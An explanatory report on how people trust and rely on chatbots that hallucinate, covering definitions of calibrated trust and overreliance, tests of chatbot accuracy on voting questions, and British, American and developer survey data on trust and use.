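# User trust in language models that can hallucinate: how awareness of errors affects use, checking and reliance

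## What do hallucination, trust and calibrated reliance mean?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot run on these models. Much of what they write in answer to factual questions is true, but some of it is false, and the false statements usually read just as smoothly. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for a fluent, plausible statement that is wrong or that the model's source does not support.

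A person who knows about hallucinations could avoid chatbots, look up every answer, or carry on as before. They could also learn to spot the wrong answers, which would help most and is probably the hardest. People often use "trust" to mean any of these responses, which causes much of the confusion in the subject.

### Why a fluent answer can be false

A language model produces sentences about obscure facts in the same way as sentences about famous ones, and it needs far less training text to learn grammar and an assured tone than to learn every fact. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a question about which US television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. A model trained on almost no text about the programme can still name a station. Yona and colleagues argue that most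 recent gains in factual accuracy have come from getting models to learn more facts, and that developers have made much less progress on getting models to distinguish what they have learned from what they have not.

A model could avoid some errors by declining to answer when its confidence is low, but it would also withhold many correct answers, because confidence separates right answers from wrong ones rather poorly. On a scale where 1.0 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance, Yona and colleagues found that published results for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a model with a score of 0.71 that gets 25% of its questions wrong. Cutting its errors to 5% meant withholding 52% of its correct answers. Even at 0.85, the loss is about 28%. Few companies want to sell a chatbot that withholds that much, so their models answer anyway and get some questions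 wrong.

Definitions of hallucination differ on borderline cases. Yona and colleagues would limit the term to confident errors, excluding a wrong answer that comes with an honest "I'm not sure". Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, include any plausible output that departs from the relevant source or policy. Their definition covers cases like Air Canada's chatbot, which gave a customer misleading information even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

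Bias differs from hallucination because it is a systematic slant, and every answer that contributes to it may be true. For example, a chatbot might accurately list one candidate's failures but omit the rival's. A user can expose a hallucination with one lookup, but may notice a slant only after comparing many answers. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu reported that researchers collecting chatbots' election answers said it was too early for firm conclusions about systemic bias because they were still working out how to analyse the data rigorously.

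Counting only factual errors can give a much lower failure rate than also counting bias and poor sourcing. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on news topics. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, so more than half failed without containing a factual error.

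### How often chatbots are wrong

Questions about how to vote make a good test, because official answers exist and a mistake can lose someone their vote. McQue's NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), published on the eve of the November 2026 US midterm elections, drew on a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools. The consultancy Dewey Square Group was running the test for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

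The chatbots varied widely around the average, with Claude wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the testers had asked some questions through its programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had compared answers from the interface and the website and found them similar.

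De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) describe a second large test in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. In June 2026 they asked the free default models of six developers 15 ordinary voter questions about each of ten US states, with web search switched on. In English, 12% of the answers were wrong or outdated, and another 16% were right at the core but unclear or missing something a voter would need. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave an accurate and complete answer 89% of the time, and Meta's Muse Spark did so 61% of the time. The average share of accurate and complete answers across all six models fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish. The ten states were deliberately chosen as hard cases, with recent rule changes and disputes. Each model was asked each question only once, so small differences between models mean little.

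Other tests on much the same subject have found very different error rates. States United's *AI and Elections* describes 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search in early 2026, none of which contained a verifiable factual error. A few months earlier, the rate had been 7–8%. The absence of errors was partly due to Google replacing many of its written summaries with lists of links midway through the test, since a bare list of links contains no claims that could be wrong. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reported on a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides that found chatbots getting basic information wrong at rates as high as 48%.

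Topic also matters. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Chatbots did better than ordinary search engines at handling false stories that foreign states had spread, while the AI summaries at the top of search results did worse.

Web access makes a large difference on some tests. One is FActScore, which checks each claim in biographies that a model writes. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart of results for its 2025 models, shows an error rate of 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking on this test. The companion chart, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, shows 1.0%.

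Model size also matters. When OpenAI re-ran conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, its larger models tended to do better than its smaller ones (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). The flagship model, Sol, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5. These conversations are unusually error-prone, so the results don't show how often the models make errors in everyday use.

The question "how far should I trust AI?" therefore has no single answer. The right level of trust when asking ChatGPT about a registration deadline differs from the right level when asking Claude about the same deadline, and a software update can suddenly change either one.

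### Trust, skepticism, verification and reliance

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot for the last day to register. Her trust is how far she expects the chatbot's answers to be right. Skepticism is recognising that this date may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is comparing it with another source, such as the state's election website. Reliance is how she acts on the answer, such as whether she plans around the date.

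Blanchard and colleagues separate skepticism, verification and reliance in this way, and complain that existing studies often conflate them. The three need not occur together. The voter may doubt the date but use it anyway because she is in a hurry. She may look it up, land on a page about the previous election and wrongly conclude that the date is correct. Or she may reject the date on a hunch.

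Readers may doubt an answer because it looks odd or contradicts something they know. They may also doubt it because of its subject, if they know that chatbots often make mistakes about citations or the details of a policy, for example. A convincing hallucination shows few signs of error, so readers who doubt only odd-looking answers can easily miss it.

Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. People also rely on a system to save time, reduce their workload or find out what it can do, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. A survey about trust and an experiment that records which answers people followed therefore measure different things, and one can fall while the other stays the same. Skepticism is even harder to observe. Nearly all the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed measured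 reliance, but few measured skepticism, so researchers often infer greater skepticism from lower reliance.

### Calibrated trust

People's trust in an automated system should match what the system can and cannot do, and trust that does so is called calibrated. John Lee and Katrina See set out this standard account in 2004 for automated systems in general, and *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) applies it to language models. Overtrust exceeds the system's real reliability and leads people to accept its errors. When trust falls short of that reliability, people miss out on help they could have had. Lee and See called this distrust, but Ryser and colleagues prefer "undertrust" because it draws attention to the missed opportunity.

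By the October 2026 figures, for example, someone who expects nine in ten of ChatGPT's answers about voting to be right has calibrated trust. Someone who expects the same of Claude overtrusts it, and someone who expects ChatGPT to be right half the time undertrusts it. Any of these people could change category without changing their expectations, because the models' accuracy keeps changing.

Ryser and colleagues also treat calibration as a loop, in which each experience with the system affects the user's next judgement of it. Such a loop can correct overtrust only if users find out about the errors.

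In everyday speech, people mix trust with what is at stake. One participant in Ryser and colleagues' survey reported trusting ChatGPT's information 100% where a mistake would be fine, but about 70–80% where the information had to be correct. The stakes affect how sure a person wants to be before acting, not how accurate the chatbot is, so this difference is about reliance rather than trust. Researchers also mix the two, as when Ryser and colleagues describe overtrust as excessive reliance.

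### Overreliance and underreliance

Calibrated trust concerns an average. A person can have exactly the right opinion of a chatbot's accuracy and still follow the wrong answers. Two measures pick this up:

- Overreliance is the number of wrong answers a person accepts, divided by the number of wrong answers they saw.
- Underreliance is the number of correct answers a person rejects, divided by the number of correct answers they saw.

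Appropriate reliance means keeping both overreliance and underreliance low. In the broad sense, underreliance also includes avoiding a chatbot that would have helped. The fraction of correct answers that users reject doesn't count people who do this, since they never ask for an answer.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. Ana accepts 80 of them at random, so on average she accepts 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Ben also accepts 80, but he chooses well and accepts 76 right answers and 4 wrong ones. Both accept 80% of the answers, which matches the model's accuracy. The table also includes Cal, who accepts everything. A good decision in the table means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

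| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overreliance | Underreliance | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 20% | 68 |
| Ben | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 20% | 5% | 92 |
| Cal | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 0% | 80 |

Ben can tell correct answers from wrong ones, an ability called discrimination that Ana lacks. Despite her caution, Ana makes twelve fewer good decisions than Cal, who does not think about the answers at all.

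Accepting a falsehood is usually worse than passing up a truth, but no weighting of the two errors makes Ana's policy better than both accepting every answer, as Cal does, and rejecting every answer. If accepting a falsehood is *k* times worse, Ana's total loss is 16*k* + 16, Cal's is 20*k*, and a person who rejected every answer would lose 80. Cal does better than Ana if *k* is below 4, and the person who rejects everything does better than Ana if *k* is above 4. At exactly 4, all three lose 80. Ben loses only 4*k* + 4, which is less than any of them for *k* between a quarter and 19, though this leaves out any time he spends checking.

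For anyone who accepts answers at random, overreliance and underreliance always add up to 100%. If Ana became more suspicious and accepted only 40 answers, still at random, her overreliance would fall from 80% to 40% and her underreliance would rise from 20% to 60%. An experiment that counted only the wrong answers she accepted would show a large improvement, even though she was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

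The same distinction between calibration and discrimination applies to a model's statements about its own confidence. Yona and colleagues describe a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a reader decide which answers to believe.

Counting how often people accept a model's answer can overstate reliance, because some people would have given the same answer unaided. Ibrahim and colleagues describe two ways to address this, both of which need the person to answer once before seeing the model's advice. Researchers can count how often people switch to the model's answer or, for numerical estimates, measure how far they move towards it, which is called the weight of advice. Someone who guesses 100, sees the model's 200 and settles on 150 has moved half the distance, so the weight is 0.5.

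### Answers that are partly right

Ana and Ben's case was simple because each of their answers was either right or wrong, and they could only accept or reject it. Much of the older research on AI advice used a similar setup, in which the system offered a single label and the person agreed or disagreed. A chatbot, however, writes paragraphs that can mix correct and false claims. It may explain correctly how to register to vote, give the right deadline and then invent an identification requirement. If a voter uses the deadline and ignores the rest, it is not obvious whether she relied on the answer, or whether she was wrong to do so.

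Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the old measures fail here. People can rely on a single phrase, a sentence or the gist of an answer while doubting its details. They can accept the model's argument but reject its recommendation. In a long conversation, there may be no identifiable moment when they accept a suggestion, because an early one can shape every later question.

The scoring rule can greatly change the measured error rate. De la Fuente and colleagues had a separate grade for answers whose core was correct but which could still mislead a voter, for instance by omitting a required step. The English error rate is 12% if those answers count as right and 29% if they count as wrong. A voter who followed every answer would therefore be counted as accepting more than twice as many bad answers under the stricter rule, for the same behavior. In States United's test, ChatGPT made no factual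 errors, but 88.9% of its lists of candidates for governor omitted at least one candidate.

Scoring claim by claim does not remove the problem. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, another chart from 2025, shows error rates per claim and per response. For o3, 12.7% of individual claims were wrong, while 22.0% of responses contained at least one major wrong claim. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. Because the gap between the two rates differs so much between models, there is no fixed way to convert an error rate per claim into an error rate per response.

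Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several replacements. Researchers could plant known errors in an answer and check which ones remain in the user's finished work, or compare that work with the model's text sentence by sentence. They could also record whether people click on the sources. Their most ambitious proposal is to judge reliance by its outcome, so that a person who relies on the model and gets what they wanted has relied appropriately. This suits tasks such as planning or writing, which have no answer key, but it can mistake luck for appropriate reliance. For example, a voter who believes a false registration deadline but happens to register early would count as having relied appropriately. So far, the few experiments that directly measure reliance on language models have mostly asked people to judge whether short factual statements are true or false, which gives clear measurements but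 covers only a small part of what people use chatbots for.

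## How widely do people know that chatbots make errors, and how much do they trust them?

Most British adults worry that AI gives out inaccurate information. Yet in one recent British survey, about two-thirds of people said they trust what chatbots tell them about health, while in another, only 14% rated chatbots above five out of ten as a source of facts. Most of that gap comes from differences in what the pollsters asked, whom they asked and which answers they counted as trust.

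### How many people know about the errors

The best figures on how many people worry about AI's accuracy come from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026), which surveyed 30,698 people at randomly chosen addresses between November 2025 and March 2026. Respondents chose from a list of possible risks from AI. The risk that information may not be accurate came top at 74%, ahead of privacy and security (69%), the spread of false or misleading information (64%) and job losses (63%). Only 3% had no concerns. About one household in four replied, so the sample isn't perfect, but it should represent the country better than a panel of people who signed up to take surveys online.

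Ticking a box in a survey is an imperfect measure of whether someone knows about hallucinations. Some people may not have thought about errors until they read the list, and others may know about them but leave the box unticked because they aren't bothered. Having heard of AI is an even weaker measure. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 96% of US adults have heard or read at least a little about AI, but that could include anything from robot vacuum cleaners to fake court citations.

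In *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding*, a YouGov poll, 23% of Britons who use AI to look up facts said they run into hallucinations very or fairly often, 33% said infrequently or rarely, and 17% said they had never noticed one. Among people who look up facts with AI every day, 33% said they run into hallucinations often and 11% said they had never noticed one.

Most of that 11% have probably received wrong answers without realising it, though a few may have started using chatbots only recently. Even if only one answer in fifty were wrong, a person who asked one question a day would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of going a year without a wrong answer. People can only report the errors they catch, so someone who is bad at catching them will say the chatbot is reliable.

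### What 80,508 Claude users said

The largest study of what users worry about is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. During one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. People in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The interviewer asked what they most wanted AI to do for them, whether AI had made any progress towards that, and whether it could develop in ways that went against their hopes or values. Claude also sorted the replies into categories, and one reply could go into several.

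The most common concern was unreliability (26.7%), which covers hallucinations, inaccuracy, fake citations and the burden of checking. Next came jobs and the economy (22.3%), loss of human autonomy (21.9%) and the decline of people's thinking skills (16.3%). About 11% of people raised no concerns, and the average person raised 2.3 concerns.

DSIT's respondents also cited inaccuracy more often than jobs, but both British percentages are nearly three times as high as Anthropic's. The most likely reason is that DSIT showed people a list of concerns, while Claude users had to think of their own. The order of the concerns is therefore more informative than the percentages.

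Only about 5% of the Claude users brought up bias or discrimination, though the others don't necessarily think AI is fair. When DSIT asked British adults directly, 71% agreed that legislation is needed to reduce bias in AI systems. Bias is harder to notice than a wrong date, which may be why few people mention it unprompted.

Anthropic also counted everyone who substantively discussed unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions at any point in the interview. 37% did so, while 22% described AI as helping them decide. Anthropic compared five such pairs of benefits and harms, including learning versus mental decline and emotional support versus dependence, and this was the only pair in which more people mentioned the harm.

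Of the people who described unreliability as a harm, 79% had experienced it themselves, compared with 46% of those who worried about declining thinking skills. One American researcher recalled a long run of answers that were "internally consistent, confident, and wrong in subtle but compounding ways". Nearly half of the lawyers had experienced unreliability themselves, and lawyers also reported the highest rate of real help with decisions. Many people who have been let down by AI also seem to benefit a lot from it.

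The 37% and 22% are the shares of people who mentioned a harm or a benefit, so they don't show that AI spoils more decisions than it improves. People may find it easier to bring up one memorable mistake than many uneventful successes. When the interviewer asked people whether AI had ever taken a step towards what they wanted, 81% said yes.

The sample also included only active users of one company's product, so it excluded people who had tried Claude, disliked its errors and left. The interview asked about hopes before concerns, which Anthropic concedes may have led people to focus on the positive. Some people may also have been more polite about AI because an AI was interviewing them. The question about concerns asked how AI might develop, so people annoyed by today's mistakes may not have thought to mention them there.

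Claude's sorting adds some uncertainty too. Anthropic's quotations under "misinformation", a category meant for things like deepfakes and propaganda, include a complaint about an assistant that "sounds sure but is often wrong". That complaint is about unreliability, and Claude may have counted it in both categories, since a reply could go into several. Still, the example shows that the boundary between them is unclear.

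### Trust in ChatGPT and trust in answers people have seen

For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US) in June and July 2025. One question listed 13 products and asked "how much do you trust or distrust the following generative AI chatbots or tools". On average, 29% said they trust ChatGPT and 17% said they distrust it.

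Only the 54% who had seen an AI-written answer in their search results in the past week were asked the other question, "do you trust or distrust these answers". Of that group, 50% said they trust them and 20% said they distrust them.

About half of the gap between 29% and 50% comes from people who had never heard of ChatGPT. They made up 27% of the sample and were counted as not trusting it in the 29% figure. If we leave them out, trust in ChatGPT rises to 40%. The effect is larger for less famous products. Only 3% of people said they trust Claude, but 93% had never heard of it.

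The other ten points probably have several causes. The second question is about something people had read in the past week rather than a brand name, and they had read it through a search engine they already used. Google's AI search answers come from its Gemini models, but only 18% of people said they trust Gemini, or 36% of those who had heard of it. Some people must trust Gemini's answers without connecting them with Gemini.

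The Reuters Institute also asked people to explain their answers, and many who trusted the search answers cited speed. One trusted them "because it's fast and saves me time" and because the answer was usually close to what they wanted. Speed is a good reason to use a tool, but it has no bearing on whether the answers are true. Others said they trust AI only for a first pass and check elsewhere on subjects like health or politics. The 50% who said they trust the answers can include both groups.

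People can find an AI answer useful without trusting it. In *Do the British public trust search engine AI summaries?* (Pheby, 2025), 52% of the Britons who had seen AI summaries in their search results called them useful. A few months later, only 40% of those the Reuters Institute asked in the UK said they trust such answers.

### From 14% to 71% in one country

Several surveys in Britain have asked different questions about trust, so the questions can be compared without also comparing countries. The highest figures come from *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), based on a survey of 2,002 adults in December 2025. Respondents rated how far they trust the accuracy of information from various sources on six topics, choosing "not at all", "not very much", "somewhat" or "very much". The share who trust chatbots at least somewhat was 63% for elections, 67% for health,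 69% for legal matters, 70% for climate change and 71% for public services, but only 38% for advice on personal relationships.

YouGov found the lowest level of trust, at 14%. In the survey about hallucinations, it asked people to rate chatbots from 0 to 10 as sources of factual information, and counted 6 or more as trust.

Part of the difference comes from who was surveyed. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up for studies, and 93% of their sample had used a chatbot. They cite a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC in which 58% of the public had used one and 35% did so every week. About 68% of Enock and Margetts's sample were weekly users, and their odds of trusting chatbots were three to five times those of other people. A rough calculation with these figures suggests that trust in chatbots on health would fall from 67% to about 57% if only 35% of the sample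 were weekly users, so the unusual sample accounts for only about ten points of the difference.

The scale probably matters more. Someone who trusts chatbots "somewhat" might well give them 5 out of 10, and so count as trusting in Enock and Margetts' survey but not in YouGov's. Counting only those who trust chatbots "very much" lowers Enock and Margetts' figure for health to 18%, close to YouGov's 14%.

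| Survey | What people judged | Who answered | Share who trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2025 | Chatbots as a source of facts, 6 or more out of 10 | British adults | 14% |
| Reuters Institute, June 2025 | ChatGPT | UK adults | 20% |
| Reuters Institute, June 2025 | AI search answers | UK adults who had seen one in the past week | 40% |
| Enock and Margetts, December 2025 | Accuracy of chatbots on health, "very much" | UK adults on Prolific | 18% |
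| Enock and Margetts, December 2025 | Accuracy of chatbots on health, at least "somewhat" | UK adults on Prolific | 67% |

Surveys also differ on whether people trust chatbots more than the news. YouGov found that 46% of Britons trust television news, far more than trust chatbots, and in the Reuters Institute's survey 45% of people in the UK trust the news and 20% trust ChatGPT. But Enock and Margetts found that more people trust chatbots than "newspapers and television" on every topic, for example 67% to 42% on health. This may be because they grouped all newspapers and television together. YouGov asked about tabloids separately, and only 13% rated them 6 or more for trust.

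Trust also varies within YouGov's survey, depending on how much people use AI. Of the people who look up facts with AI every day, 43% rated their trust in chatbots at 6 or more, compared with 3% of those who have never used AI. A national average therefore depends heavily on how many people use chatbots, and it can rise as more people start using them. It's hard to tell from a single survey whether using chatbots increases people's trust or the people who already trust them are more likely to use them.

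News coverage can make the level of trust even harder to judge. Workplace Journal's *Most Brits who use AI do not trust chatbots for work information* (July 2025) reported YouGov's findings, but YouGov asked about trust in factual information in general, and people who gave chatbots 5 out of 10 didn't say they distrust them.

The British figures support the conclusion that many people know chatbots make errors and trust them anyway. DSIT found that 74% of adults were concerned about inaccurate information, and in the same winter Enock and Margetts found that 67% trusted chatbots on health. If both numbers held for the same population, at least 41% of people would both worry about errors and trust the answers at least somewhat. With the lower estimate of 57% for trust, the minimum would be 31%.

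### Trust in news, decisions and companies

Some survey questions reported as "trust in AI" aren't about chatbots' answers. In December 2025, YouGov found that only 18% of UK adults trust AI systems to make decisions or take actions. A person could reasonably trust a chatbot's information about trains and still not want it to buy the tickets.

Surveys about news often ask people to compare AI with a human, and someone can trust both and still prefer the human. In *Adults' Media Use and Attitudes Report 2025* (2025), from the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, 52% of adults who had heard of AI said they would be more likely to trust an article written by a human, and 15% chose one written by AI. Price (2026) reports a newer Ofcom finding that 57% trust AI-generated news less than news from humans. Just over a third of UK adults, and half of those under 35, trusted AI to produce accurate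 summaries, according to BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News*. Many of these people were judging something they don't use, since only 10% of people get news from chatbots, according to the Reuters Institute's international *Digital News Report 2026*.

*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) describes a May 2026 Morning Consult survey of 1,048 US adults. In the survey, 36% said they don't trust AI at all, up from 27% the previous August, and another 27% said they trust it only "a little". The report combines these two groups and concludes that nearly two-thirds of Americans distrust AI. But when the same people chose between several statements about AI, 64% picked one saying that it can be trusted for most tasks, many tasks or a few select ones.

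Trust in AI companies is just as sensitive to wording. In the May survey, the share who trust AI companies to use AI responsibly was 14 points lower than the share who don't. Morning Consult also tracks whether people trust individual AI brands "to do the right thing", and in April the average brand had 8.5 points more trust than distrust. On average, 58% of people had no opinion about a given brand. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports a CNN poll from June in which 69% trusted AI companies only a little or not at all to do what is best for their users. None of these questions is about accuracy, and a company's motives don't show whether its chatbot gets most facts right.

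Surveys disagree on whether more people in the UK trust ChatGPT than distrust it. The Reuters Institute found in June 2025 that more people distrusted it. Morning Consult found trust ahead by 11 points in April 2026, up 4.6 points from a year earlier, so it already had trust ahead before the Reuters Institute found the opposite.

### Whether the trust is warranted

None of these percentages measures whether people's trust matches chatbots' accuracy, because an answer like "somewhat" can't be compared with an error rate. If two people both trust a chatbot "somewhat", one might expect it to be right 60% of the time and the other 95%.

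The consumer group Which? found in September 2025 that around half of AI users had reasonable trust in AI. Which? also tested chatbots, and in *Can you trust AI?* Andrew Laughlin describes asking ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a British tax-free savings account. The allowance is £20,000, but ChatGPT did not correct the figure and gave advice that could have led a user to break the tax rules. This is worrying, but one bad answer doesn't show that these users' trust is misplaced. Judging that would require the error rate on ordinary money questions and a clearer idea of what respondents meant by "reasonable".

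Pollsters could judge much better whether people's trust in ChatGPT matches its accuracy by asking for a number, such as how many out of ten answers about savings accounts they expect it to get right. Researchers could then ask ChatGPT the same kind of questions and compare its score with people's estimates. They would need to repeat the test whenever companies replaced their models.

Even that would only measure calibration on average, and wouldn't show whether people can pick out the wrong answers. Many users think they can. ABC News reports a June 2026 poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation, in which 29% of Americans said they use AI at least monthly for health information or advice. Of these, 56% were confident that they can tell whether a chatbot's health information is true, but the poll didn't test whether they could.

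## Does knowing about errors and bias keep people from using chatbots?

Worry about errors probably keeps some people from using chatbots, but fewer than surveys first suggest. Many people use AI every day while doubting its accuracy, and the most common reason Americans give for not using chatbots is a lack of interest. Doubts seem to affect which tasks people give to AI more than whether they use it at all.

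### Why half of American adults don't use chatbots

In Pew Research Center's survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 49% said they use chatbots. Pew showed everyone else five possible reasons for not using them and asked how much each one applied. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60% of these non-users, concern about personal information for 54%, and distrust of chatbots' accuracy for 45%. Not knowing how to use them was a major reason for 29%, and fear that others would judge them for 3%.

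The non-users who named accuracy as a major reason make up 23% of all US adults, but they wouldn't all start using chatbots if the errors went away. Since 60% of non-users named lack of interest, at most 40% can have named accuracy but not lack of interest, which is about 20% of adults. Many of those people may also worry about privacy. On the other hand, some people may have lost interest because they heard that chatbots make things up, and Pew's question can't separate them from people who never wanted a chatbot.

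A bigger problem is that Pew asked only non-users this question. If just as many users distrust chatbots' accuracy, distrust can't explain why half the country uses them and half doesn't. Some users do share this concern, since unreliability was the most common worry in Anthropic's interviews with Claude users.

Two-thirds of non-users think they are unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and about one in five think it at least somewhat likely. However, some of them already read AI answers in search results. In the same survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so at least 11% of adults, or about a fifth of non-users, read these summaries but don't use chatbots. They can still encounter hallucinations in the summaries.

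Chatbot use has kept growing. In August 2024, 33% of US adults had ever used a chatbot and 28% had heard a lot about them. By February 2026, 49% used one and 44% had heard a lot. What people heard about errors in those 18 months didn't stop the growth, though use might have grown faster without it.

### Does trust lead to use, or does use build trust?

*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, shows a close link between trust and use. Across the countries surveyed, 20% of people trust news from chatbots, with 44% of users and 17% of non-users doing so. "Users" almost certainly means the 10% who get news from chatbots each week, not everyone who uses a chatbot for anything, because the three percentages are consistent only if about a tenth of the sample are users.

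With that 10%, we can work out roughly how 1,000 people would divide up:

| | Get news from chatbots | Don't get news from chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Trust news from chatbots | 44 | 153 |
| Don't say they trust it | 56 | 747 |

People who trust news from chatbots are about three times as likely as everyone else to use chatbots for news (22% against 7%). But over half of the people who get news from chatbots don't say they trust it, and more than three-quarters of the people who trust it don't use chatbots for news.

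The Reuters Institute thinks trust plays an important role in whether people use chatbots for news at all. Getting news from a chatbot is still a deliberate choice, whereas people often come across news on social media while doing something else. This would explain why trust and use are more closely linked for chatbots than for social media, both across countries and across individuals.

That is plausible, but use could also build trust. Someone might ask a chatbot about the news a few times, get sensible answers and start to trust it. Or people who notice errors might stop asking, leaving mostly satisfied users. Any of these could explain the results in the table above.

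Comparing countries doesn't settle the question either. Much of the growth in using chatbots for news came from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe, where people already get more of their news through online platforms. People there may both trust and use chatbots more because they are used to getting news from technology companies.

Changes in trust and use over time are more informative. If trust leads people to use AI, use should fall when trust falls, whereas if using AI builds trust, trust should rise when use rises.

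### Developers use tools they distrust

Among software developers, trust fell sharply while use rose. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, surveys developers every year. Its *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) reports that 84% use AI tools or plan to, while 46% don't trust the accuracy of the output. Excluding those who only planned to use them, the 84% falls to 79%, according to its *A look back before we look forward* (2026). If the 79% and the 46% are shares of the same group of developers, at least 25% of that group used tools whose accuracy they distrusted.

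| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 62% | 79% |
| View AI tools favourably | 72% | 60% |
| Trust their accuracy | 43% | 33% |
| Distrust their accuracy | 31% | 46% |

Stack Overflow published two different trust figures for 2025. Waters (2026), in *Developers Lean on AI More, But Report Growing Doubts About Accuracy*, quotes 33% from the survey's results pages and 29% from the company's own analysis. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports a fall from 40% to 29%, while The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports a fall from 43% to 33%.

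The lower pair of numbers probably includes only developers who "somewhat trust" AI, not those who "highly trust" it (3% of the total in 2025). Stack Overflow combines the two groups when it compares countries, so 33% is the better figure. Trust fell by about ten points on either count.

Stack Overflow also warns that the neutral option it introduced in 2025 makes the years harder to compare, but this change is unlikely to explain the fall in trust. A new neutral option should have drawn people away from both trust and distrust. Instead, the share of developers who neither trusted nor distrusted AI fell from about 26% to 21%, and distrust rose by 15 points.

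Overall, use of AI rose even as trust in it fell. But within the 2025 survey, more frequent users trusted AI more. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) puts trust at 49% among daily users and 30% among weekly users.

These results can all be true if many of the new users were reluctant. If only people who used AI answered the question about trust, users who trusted AI made up about 27% of all developers in 2024 (43% of 62%) and 26% in 2025 (33% of 79%). The whole fall in trust could then have come from newcomers who didn't trust the tools, without anyone changing their mind. That is an extreme case, and some existing users probably lost trust too.

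Developers can have good reasons to use a tool they distrust. Their employers may expect it, or the tool may save time even after they fix its mistakes. The most common complaint in 2025, which 66% of respondents picked, was about AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite", but such code can still be a useful start.

The spread of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with less supervision, is an even clearer case. Waters reports that 87% of respondents in 2025 were concerned about the accuracy of agents' information. At that time, 31% of developers used agents, and in a smaller Stack Overflow survey in April 2026, 59% did. Agents improved a lot in between, so some of the concern may have faded. But if concern were enough to put people off, concern this widespread would have kept agents rare.

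### What changed in the 2026 developer survey

Stack Overflow (2026) changed its survey question from how much developers trust AI's accuracy to when they trust it. Asked to choose between statements, 48% picked "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". Another 16% trusted AI only for low-risk tasks, 16% for many tasks but not important decisions, and 7% for important decisions as well. Only 12% didn't trust it for most work tasks.

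Stack Overflow adds up the first four groups and concludes that 87% of developers have some trust in AI, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The two figures aren't comparable, because a developer who said in 2025 that they somewhat distrust AI could choose the most popular statement in 2026 without changing their opinion. The 31% also doesn't match either of the figures published for 2025. The share of developers with a favourable view of AI tools is easier to compare, and it rose only from 60% to 62%.

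The new question still shows how developers handle their doubts. Nearly half say their trust depends on whether they can easily check the result, and the work developers give to AI fits this. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they already know and 61% use it for debugging, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot the live systems that customers depend on. Developers can usually spot a mistake in familiar code before it does harm, while a mistake on a live system can take down a website. Some of this restraint may come from company rules rather than developers' own caution.

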